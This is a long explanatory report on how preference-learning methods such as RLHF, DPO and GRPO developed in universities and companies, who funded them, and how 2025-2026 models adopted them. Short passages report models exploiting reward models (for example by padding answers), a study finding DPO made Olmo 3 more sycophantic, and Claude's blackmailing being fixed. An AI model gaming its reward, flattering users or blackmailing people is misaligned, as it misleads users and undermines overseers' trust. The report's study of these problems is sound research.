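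OpenAI usually used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for this stage. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have to run the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and normally a fourth network that estimates expected reward. Ouyang and colleagues also found that this training made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training.

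### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective but found a way to train on the pairs directly. The first step is to work out which model would score best on the objective. For a given prompt, the answer is:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

This takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

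r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the RLHF objective turns the objective into:

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_best)

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The divergence in the second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if π equals π_best. The objective is therefore highest when the model is π_best, which proves the formula.

Researchers already knew this formula, but it was hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues avoided calculating it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels:

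P(A beats B) = σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

This probability contains no reward model. The DPO loss is its negative logarithm, with the preferred answer as A and the rejected one as B. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it trains the language model itself.

In an example pair with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and a little over a third as likely to give the rejected one.

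- Margin: 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3
- Preference probability: σ(0.3) = 0.574
- Loss: −log 0.574 = 0.55

A probability of 57% seems low given how far the model has moved. With β = 0.1, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 22 for the probability to reach 90%. Small changes to each token's log-ratio can add up to that difference, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum over its tokens, and an answer may have hundreds of them.

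Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is weighted by how wrong the model is about the pair. Here the weight is 1 − 0.574, or 0.426. If the log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.574. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could badly degrade the model's output.

DPO still limits how far the model drifts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the new form can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. DPO and PPO therefore have the same ideal solution, but may reach different ones in practice. PPO trains on new answers that the model writes during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

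### Did DPO work better, or was it just simpler?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a separate classifier supplying the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO could use the true reward.

On the second task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

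The third task, dialogue, is weaker evidence that DPO beats PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available model trained with PPO but could not get it to do better than the same model without PPO training. They instead used a stand-in for PPO, generating 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, but this doesn't show how it would compare with a carefully tuned PPO model.

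GPT-4 was a reasonable judge, since its choices matched people's about as often as people's choices matched each other's. But it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers told it to consider concision. The experiments are good evidence that DPO could match the more complicated method on small models, but only modest evidence that it was better. Rafailov and colleagues left open how it would perform on much larger models.

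DPO's simplicity may have mattered more to universities than a few percentage points of performance. It needs no reinforcement-learning loop, and researchers can reuse preference data that others have published. A group with one suitable chip can try it in a few hours.

### Search engines, Tetris and swarms of robots

Academics were working on methods for learning from human judgements well before anyone applied them to large language models, and most had other uses in mind.

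In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue and Joachims at Cornell wanted to improve search engines using people's clicks. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and compare how many clicks each method's links get. This comparison doesn't require an absolute score for a page of results, which a click can't provide.

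Yue and Joachims' algorithm keeps a current ranking method and repeatedly tests it against a slightly different one. If the new method wins, the algorithm moves a small step towards it. They proved that the average loss from showing people inferior results shrinks towards zero over time. In simulations with Microsoft search data, the algorithm performed nearly as well as a standard method that used much more detailed information about each document. The chance that one ranking method beat another depended on the gap between their hidden values, and in the experiments they used the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry model.

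*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a different approach, a system called TAMER developed at the University of Texas at Austin. A person watches a program at work and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback and chooses the action it expects the person to approve of most.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. By the third game, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines per game. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing useful in the first hundred. TAMER isn't strictly preference learning because it doesn't use comparisons, but its learned model of a person's approval resembles later reward models.

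Two groups then brought comparisons into reinforcement learning. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli showed a judge two short stretches of behaviour and asked which was better. The judge was a program that already had a good method for doing the task. Choosing the questions carefully made a big difference on some tasks. In a simulation of a car driving out of a valley, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

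In France, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind. An expert may know what the whole swarm should do without being able to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate the right behaviour. With APRIL, the expert only has to judge whether each new attempt is better than the best so far. After about 15 comparisons, it matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration, both on the car problem and in a simulation of cancer treatment. A program again made the judgements, so neither group had shown that the approach worked with real people, who get tired and make mistakes.

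### What OpenAI and DeepMind added

Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, and at DeepMind. They said that their algorithm took the same basic approach as the French group's, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They also discussed TAMER but did not cite Yue and Joachims, whose Cornell research is therefore better described as parallel work than as a direct source of RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues did discuss dueling bandits as related work.

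The companies added scale and real people. Contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds while a neural network learned a reward from their choices. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots, without access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of Qbert. But with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which nobody knew how to specify with a formula.

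A university could have afforded the experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Hiring people who knew how to make the system work might have been harder for a university.

InstructGPT applied the same idea to a commercial language model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's output. They preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, but it was no better on two tests of social bias.

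Work on these ideas then moved back to a university, Stanford, where Rafailov and colleagues started with the objective that OpenAI had used. They trained on about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels from Anthropic, and on summary comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected.

### Who paid

The table lists only the funders that the researchers named, so a university or public institute doesn't count as a funder just because it employed one of them. The last row is Im and Li's first paper, about which values models learn fastest in preference training.

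| Work | Where | Public money named | Other support named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandits: Yue and Joachims, 2009 | Cornell | NSF, two awards | Yahoo, Microsoft |
| TAMER: Knox and Stone, 2009 | Texas at Austin | NSF fellowship, DARPA | None |
| Comparing short stretches of behaviour: Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012 | Oregon State | Office of Naval Research | None |
| APRIL: Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Paris-Sud, CNRS and Inria | European Union, French National Research Agency | None |
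| Learning from clips: Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | None | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| InstructGPT: Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | None | No outside funder |
| DPO: Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Stanford | Office of Naval Research | Stanford seed grant and computing, a Knight-Hennessy fellowship, CIFAR fellowships |
| Learning dynamics: Im and Li, 2024 | Wisconsin-Madison | NSF, Air Force, Navy | A philanthropic fund |

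Every academic project in the table had some public money, and neither company project listed any. CIFAR is partly government-funded, so DPO may have had a little more public support than the table shows.

Defence agencies helped to fund four of the six academic projects, as many as NSF and the European agencies put together. Company funding also started early. In 2009, Yahoo and Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in better search engines, were supporting this research alongside NSF.

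None of the work from before 2017 was about aligning language models, so a search for alignment grants in 2012 would have missed all of it.

### What an acknowledgement can prove

Acknowledgements show who funded a paper, but seldom what each grant paid for. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014), a later paper on the same problem as Yue and Joachims's, lists two NSF awards along with European, Israeli and Technion-Cornell grants, but the list doesn't show which funder mattered most.

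Some of the funding was for a person rather than a project. Knox's NSF fellowship supported him as a doctoral student, and he might have held it even if he had worked on something else. Judging by its number, the Navy grant behind DPO was awarded in fiscal 2020, so the Navy almost certainly approved it before anyone had thought of DPO. This is a point in favour of flexible grants, but the Navy can't claim to have spotted the idea.

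Acknowledgements also rarely mention the salaries of professors or of staff at public research institutes. The news site Army Technology reported that the US Army Research Laboratory worked with the University of Texas on Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses deep learning. The article identifies who did the research but not which budget paid for it.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the public money. Christiano and colleagues' own account is good evidence that they used publicly funded ideas, which an acknowledgement alone could not show. But they might have arrived at something similar anyway, because the Bradley–Terry model was already 65 years old and several groups had started working on learning from comparisons at about the same time. Cancelling any one of the early grants would probably not have delayed the idea for long.

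The early groups at Cornell, Texas, Oregon State and in France all had public funding. If one had lost it, another might have done the same work, but that doesn't show whether companies would have done it if all the groups had lost their funding. Similarly, deriving DPO takes almost no equipment, but the people who thought of it still needed financial support, and the OpenAI researchers who were already using the same objective had not published it first.

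The choice of papers creates another bias. These projects are in the table because they proved important or belong to the same line of work. The same agencies must have funded plenty of research that produced nothing useful, so the table can't show what return they got on their money.

### Whose preferences, and how reliable?

Publicly funded researchers are now working on several weaknesses in the methods above, one of which is that a single score hides disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to a particular group of contractors, who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and who followed instructions that OpenAI had written. In most cases, only one contractor judged each comparison.

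RLHF can turn a small majority preference into near-uniform behavior. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores blunt answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives each kind half the time, RLHF produces 60% blunt answers with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1. DPO has the same ideal solution, so it has the same problem.

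John Duchi's Alignment Project grant at Stanford is partly for work on this kind of failure, but it is too early to expect results.

Im and Li's second paper on DPO is about how well a model ranks pairs of answers it did not see in training. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model can rank new pairs correctly with high probability after a limited amount of training. The guarantee gets harder to achieve as the data cover a wider range of values. A company that wants to serve people with very different values may therefore need a lot more data, though a bound of this kind doesn't give the exact amount for a frontier model.

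Raters can also be inconsistent in ways the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three choices. Raters may also judge by a different standard from the one researchers assume. When two clips show a robot walking to a door, one rater might prefer the robot that got closer, and another the robot that made better decisions from a worse starting point.

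*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the 2025 paper from NSF-supported laboratories, addresses this problem. Knox and Stone co-wrote it, 16 years after TAMER. The team tried to bring people's choices closer to a preference model, whereas researchers usually change the model to fit people. Three studies tested showing people the quantities the model assumes they use, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. All three interventions had a significant effect.

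The first method has limited practical use because it requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to learn. Training raters and rewording questions are more promising because a company could do both cheaply. There is some risk of teaching people to give tidy answers that no longer reflect what they want. The researchers meant to change only how people expressed their preferences, but whether they succeeded is easier to check in a simple game than in a conversation about medical treatment.

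A third weakness is that the language model can learn to exploit the reward model. If raters tend to favour longer answers, the reward model will probably learn to do the same, and the language model can then get a higher score by padding its answers. DPO leaves out the reward model but has the same weakness, because the language model learns the bias directly from the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight fall in performance late in one of their training runs and wondered whether this kind of exploitation was the cause.

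Daniel Brown's NSF safety grant at Utah concerns a related worry, that a system may infer the wrong reward from human judgements. One general approach is to keep track of several rewards that would all explain those judgements and avoid actions that would be terrible under any of them. This is fairly manageable for a robot with a few possible goals but much harder for a language model, where a great many rewards could explain the same set of comparisons.

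*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from a University of Massachusetts Amherst group, presents another inference-time method, which steers a model while it is answering and leaves its parameters unchanged. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model breaks a safety limit, and raises the penalty if the model keeps breaking it. Developers could tighten the limit without retraining the model. But if the measure of safety is itself a learned score, the model may find ways to exploit that score too.

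## Which academic preference-learning methods reached frontier models

DPO is the clearest example of a university method that reached large commercial models, but most developers who describe their 2026 models no longer use it. They rely mainly on reinforcement learning methods that companies developed, although some still train on people's preferences.

Their reports use three terms that need explaining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by running code against a set of tests, so developers don't need a reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that takes less compute. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. On-policy distillation combines several models, each specialized in a different subject, into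 one. The combined model writes an answer and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token.

### Recipes for open-weight models

Nvidia still uses RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the company trained one specialist model mainly on human preferences, some of them newly collected. A reward model compared the specialist's answers with those of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Nvidia then merged this specialist with others for reasoning, images and agents. About 27% of the prompts in the merging stage went to the preference specialist, based on the published batch sizes.

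DeepSeek has moved further from older practice. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained its specialists with GRPO and dropped the usual kind of reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the model itself judges answers against written criteria, and training improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations for this.

*Motif 3* (2026), from a South Korean company, describes merging seven specialist models, six of them trained with GRPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on JetBrains' coding model, rejects RLHF as an unnecessary source of noise because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data. Two Nvidia reports, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), also emphasize reinforcement learning most.

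Some developers still use DPO. The French company Mistral used an online version for the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026). During training, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates which one people would prefer. An answer that gets stuck in a loop loses automatically. Mistral found that this worked much better than training on a fixed set of pairs, but it requires a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

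*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) combines DPO with a second loss, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), puts a DPO stage before reinforcement learning. In both cases, much of the data records no human preference. Nvidia labelled answers by whether they were correct, and for its reasoning models Ai2 assumed that a large model's answer was better than a small one's. These developers adopted DPO, Stanford's loss function, as a general training tool rather than as a way to learn what people value.

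The table also draws on *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects podcast episode in which Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who both worked on Ai2's models, discuss older and newer post-training recipes. "Company" after RLHF refers only to the large-scale version, because the underlying ideas were partly academic.

| Report | Developer and date of report | Preference or reward method | Origin of the method |
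|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Nvidia, October 2026 | RLHF and RLVR | Company; company and non-profit |
| *Motif 3* | Motif Technologies, August 2026 | GRPO | Company: DeepSeek |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek, June 2026 | GRPO, with the model as judge | Company |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Nvidia, June 2026 | RLHF and RLVR | Company; company and non-profit |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | JetBrains, May 2026 | GRPO with checkable answers | Company: DeepSeek |
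| *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* | Nvidia, April 2026 | DPO with a second loss | University: Stanford |
| *Ministral 3* | Mistral, January 2026 | Online DPO | University, then company |
| *Olmo 3* | Ai2, December 2025 | DPO, then GRPO | University; company |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Nvidia, December 2025 | RLVR, then RLHF | Company and non-profit; company |
| DeepSeek-R1, in Interconnects | DeepSeek, January 2025 | GRPO | Company: DeepSeek |
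| Llama 3, in Interconnects | Meta, July 2024 | DPO | University: Stanford |

Llama 3 was the high point for DPO. Fourteen months after the Stanford paper appeared, Meta described six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta used a reward model to select good answers, trained the model on them, and then applied DPO. Meta's researchers also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and was better at teaching them to follow instructions. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, so this was strong evidence that DPO would work at scale.

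Timbers dates DPO's decline to DeepSeek-R1, after which "basically everyone else" except Ai2 dropped it. That slightly overstates the decline, since Mistral's models and Nvidia's Nano Omni are exceptions, though they are small models. Lambert suspects that DPO mainly helps developers who train on the outputs of other companies' models, because it corrects minor flaws this training leaves, and that developers with a more refined process gain less from it.

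Fashion may also have played a part. Timbers told Interconnects that Nvidia had seen large gains from an RLHF stage on an earlier Nemotron model when RLHF was already out of favour. He doubted that every change was based on rigorous tests.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose

The most capable models come from companies that publish few details about their training. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022. In its GPT-4 report a year later, it said it had used RLHF but explicitly withheld its training method and how it built its datasets. Anthropic's system cards have named human feedback, its written constitution and training in character traits, without giving the order or size of each stage. Google's Gemini reports mention reward models and reinforcement learning in similarly general terms.

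None of the three companies appears to have said whether it trains its main models with DPO. In December 2024 OpenAI began offering DPO to customers for adapting its models. This shows OpenAI thought the method good enough to sell, but it may use something quite different for its own post-training.

Almost all the evidence for DPO's adoption comes from open-weight models. Llama 3 was close to the frontier in 2024, and DeepSeek's models are not far behind it now, but nobody outside the three closed companies knows whether those companies' training methods have changed in the same way.

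### Where the researchers went

The DPO paper's three joint first authors all went to companies: Eric Mitchell to OpenAI, Archit Sharma to Google DeepMind, and Rafael Rafailov to Thinking Machines Lab. A company that hires a method's inventor can use that person's knowledge without mentioning the method in a report.

RLHF draws partly on work John Schulman did as a doctoral student at UC Berkeley. There he developed trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each training step can change a system's behaviour. He then co-founded OpenAI, where he led the development of PPO, a simpler method with much the same purpose. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT. Some of the credit belongs to the university work, although TRPO itself would have been awkward to use on a large language model.

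Non-profits lose people too. Lambert had recently left Ai2 when he recorded the Interconnects episode, and it was Timbers's last day there. Timbers had worked at DeepMind before joining Ai2, so people also move from companies to non-profits. Lambert said that Olmo 3's post-training was near the limit of what Ai2 could organise. A large company can give each specialist model its own team, while Ai2 had to keep to a few simple stages.

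These are a few well-known people, and nobody seems to have counted how many preference-learning researchers have moved. Hiring is also weak evidence about which methods a company uses. Mitchell's move doesn't show that OpenAI uses DPO, and he may have been more valuable to the company for his general skill in training models.

### Open recipes, data and benchmarks

Ai2's Tülu 3, released in November 2024 with researchers from the University of Washington, is probably the most influential open recipe. It starts with training on example answers, followed by DPO and then RLVR, a name the Tülu 3 paper introduced. According to Interconnects, much of the aim was for a smaller organisation to beat the results of Llama 3's more complicated post-training.

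Ai2 released the data and training code as well as the models. Within a month it had used the same stages for OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later switch to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter version. Olmo 3 keeps the stages in the same order. About a sixth of the prompts in its DPO data (32,778) come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset built mainly at Tsinghua University.

Olmo 3 includes an academic idea that went from proposal to released model within months. In 2025 Scott Geng and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and Ai2, proposed that preference training depends more on the gap in quality between two answers than on how good the better one is. RLHF Book's *from research to practice* contrasts their method with that of Tülu 3, which drew answers from 22 models and used GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues used two small models and treated the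 larger one's answer as the better one.

For Olmo 3, Ai2 paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Further training on the better answers alone had made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model's score from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark and from 66.2 to 70.7 on a mathematics competition. Its scores for following precise instructions fell by about three points, but the reinforcement learning stage then raised them above their earlier level.

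Because Ai2 released the model after each stage, outsiders could look for side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not fix this. Pairs judged by GPT produced less sycophancy than pairs chosen by model size, so the cheaper way of choosing pairs seems to have had a side effect that the benchmarks did not detect.

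Universities also influence companies through benchmarks. Nvidia's final merging stage for Nemotron 3.5 was partly meant to improve results on tests like LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote each. LMArena began as a student project at UC Berkeley and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into rankings. DeepSeek and Mistral report scores on MMLU and MATH, two tests whose development Berkeley researchers led.

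AI developers also use software that began in universities. Berkeley students started vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. Ai2 used it to generate answers during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has said that it used an early version of vLLM as the basis for the system that runs its models. Because vLLM is not a preference-learning method, a search of technical reports for academic algorithms would miss it.

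### What companies and non-profits developed

*Constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022, introduced training on AI feedback guided by written principles. A model first criticises its own answers using a principle, such as avoiding harm, then rewrites them, and the researchers train it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices replace human judgements of harmlessness in RLHF. Anthropic still collected human judgements of helpfulness.

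DeepSeek's use of written criteria looks more like Anthropic's method than like DPO. Mistral similarly used a language model to check its reasoning models' answers against a list of requirements, and rewarded each answer according to the share it met. Neither company necessarily took the idea from Anthropic.

Companies also did much of the work on training models with checkable answers. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it in 2025 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason without first training on worked examples. DeepSeek said it avoided a neural reward model because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it during large-scale training, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to define a step or decide whether one was right.

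Academics have improved these methods. Ai2's version of GRPO for Olmo 3 includes changes from DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and from Dr. GRPO, by a company laboratory and universities in Singapore. One change in Dr. GRPO stops training from giving extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation partly to researchers at Tsinghua and Microsoft, and Interconnects credits the version with several specialists to Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. A method often can't be credited to a university or a company alone, because the same people work for both.

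### Do the variants of DPO improve on it?

Academics have proposed dozens of changes to DPO. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the problems these changes address. Some, such as IPO, allow for mistakes in the preference data. SimPO averages over the length of an answer so that training doesn't favour long ones. New variants are still appearing, such as the one *PORT* (2026) proposed in November.

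*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants under the same conditions. Li used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times on pairs of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, then tested the trained models on 1,319 similar problems. The whole study, including experiments on larger models, took about 235 hours on H100 chips and cost roughly $705.

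| Method | Average score | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 points |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 points |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 points |
| DPO | 49.8% | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 points |

After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Xiaoyi Li concludes that researchers can safely use plain DPO and should spend their effort on data or larger models.

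The result is weaker than that advice suggests. Scores varied so much between runs that a variant needed a gain of roughly six points to pass the test. The study's claim that five runs were enough to detect a one-point gain can't be right, since ORPO's four-point gain did not count as significant. Several variants may still offer a modest improvement. A software fault also made supposedly independent runs identical. Xiaoyi Li fixed it and repeated the main comparison of a few methods, but the account of how much the fault affected the 20-method test is hard to reconcile with the variation in the scores.

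SimPO went from worst to best when model size increased to 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. The larger models used a form of training that needs fewer computing resources, but a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this didn't cause the reversal. A university that tested SimPO only on a small model would have rejected a method that might be useful to a company. The methods scored almost the same on harder mathematics and on general knowledge. Because the preference pairs came from mathematics, the study can't show which method best teaches a model what people want.

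Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested four variants on writing product reviews and found that none consistently beat DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* found that the best method depended on the benchmark and the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports fairly consistent gains from adding a new method to DPO and its variants, but researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than competing ones.

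The choice of training data may matter more. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed, changed the preference data, and found that a carefully selected mixture did better than larger individual datasets. This result is encouraging for universities, which can clean and publish data without a frontier company's computers.

### Why the record is hard to trace

Even detailed reports omit some training details. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert checked how developers had handled the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. The developers of GLM-5 removed it and DeepSeek kept a version for R1, but the report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, doesn't mention the penalty when describing reinforcement learning. Ai2's records also leave some details unclear. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tried to repeat part of OLMo 2's training and found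 that the learning rates in Ai2's experiment names differed from those in the published commands.

Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 on reasoning written by Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2, and Ai2 used answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. If one of those source models had been trained with DPO, the method could influence the new model even if the new model's developer didn't use DPO or know that it had been used.

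Several groups may have the same idea at about the same time. DeepSeek-V3 came out a month after Tülu 3 with a very similar combination of training on examples and reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers (RLVR). Neither could easily have copied the other in that time. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* points out that researchers had explored the main ideas behind RLVR before they became popular. In 2022, for example, a group at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer.

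A list of released models also leaves out the methods that nobody adopted. Of the 19 variants in Xiaoyi Li's comparison, only online DPO appears in the table of recipes above. One in 19 is a very rough success rate, since many developers don't describe their training, but it suggests that most academic methods don't get adopted the way DPO was in Llama 3.

### Three ways to read the record

The view that universities supply the methods and companies apply them at scale fits earlier methods much better than the newest recipes. It fits the early academic work on learning from comparisons, and it fits 2023 and 2024, when DPO went from Stanford to Meta. But DPO is now used mainly in small models, and the methods that replaced it came mostly from companies.

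Another view is that universities matter more for the people they train and the faults they find. If so, researchers should move steadily into companies, and outside studies should find problems that developers missed. Both have happened. But almost everyone who does this work studied at a university, so the movement of researchers is weak evidence for this view. The outside studies are better evidence, and the Olmo 3 sycophancy study is a good example. The evidence would be stronger if a developer changed its training recipe because of such a study.

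If companies lead and academics follow, new methods should appear first in company reports, and universities should then publish refinements. Large-scale RLHF, AI feedback and GRPO fit this pattern. DPO is an exception unless it counts as a refinement of OpenAI's RLHF, but by that standard almost any improvement would count as following.

On balance, companies have led in developing these methods since about 2025, at least among developers who disclose their methods. Universities played a larger part before then. Cost probably explains much of the change. A few people could work out DPO on paper and test it on modest hardware. Nvidia's main reinforcement learning stage, by contrast, used batches of 8,192 and had the model write 16 answers to each prompt, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Universities can't run training at that scale, so they can't easily invent improvements to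 it.

Academic researchers could study parts of the process if companies released more intermediate models. Lambert wants Nvidia to publish the specialist models it merges, so that outside researchers could study how merging works without first training a dozen models of their own.

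## Proposals to change where public money goes

Universities can't train models on the scale that companies do, so public funders have to decide what other work to pay universities for. Since 2024, researchers, members of Congress and think tanks have made proposals ranging from spending twenty times as much on safety to leaving alignment to the companies.

### A third of AI research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share is attractive because safety funding grows with AI spending, so a government that pays for more powerful systems also pays for more work on controlling them.

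A third of the $655 million that NSF requested for AI in fiscal 2027 is about $218 million, or 22 times the $10 million a year it planned for its dedicated safety programme. This comparison overstates the gap, because NSF also paid for the National Deep Inference Fabric, TRAILS and many individual awards outside that programme. The target also covers more than alignment, and nobody has added up all the NSF spending that would count towards it.

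A target set as a share of the budget also falls in dollar terms when the budget is cut. A third of NSF's planned AI spending for 2025 would have been $322 million, and the proposed cut would lower that target by about $100 million. In 2021, a national commission recommended far higher federal spending on AI overall. It called for spending to double every year and reach $32 billion by 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Congresswoman Foushee.

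The main objection is that the money would come from other science. The House Science Committee's hearing charter *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports that the administration wants to cut NSF's whole budget by 54.7%, and that NSF expects it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. Reserving $218 million for safety within that budget would take a great deal from other AI research.

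In a letter to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected to one such shift, a reported transfer of $300 million from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences to a White House research programme that Congress had not authorised. The letter comes from Kratsios's political opponents, and the programme isn't about alignment. But mathematics is one of the fields the UK's Alignment Project draws on, so taking money from it to fund alignment grants could partly defeat their purpose.

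Supporters can reply that the money should be new. Congress gave NSF more than twice what the administration requested for 2026, and an NSF director testified in 2021 that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved it. But Congress has shown little sign of adopting the target. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in June 2026, and none of the committee's summaries mentions a fixed share for safety.

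Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that governments should spend more on alignment because they can still fund research when regulation is blocked. Some advocates of regulation object that a safety method is useless unless a law makes companies adopt it. This is overstated, since Anthropic fixed Claude's blackmailing without being legally required to, but the objection is stronger for methods that would make a product slower or more expensive.

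### Research that companies leave undone

A cheaper proposal is to keep the budget the same but spend it on subjects that companies neglect. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, urged the White House and NSF to make AI assurance and security priorities in the national AI research plan, so that every agency would share them.

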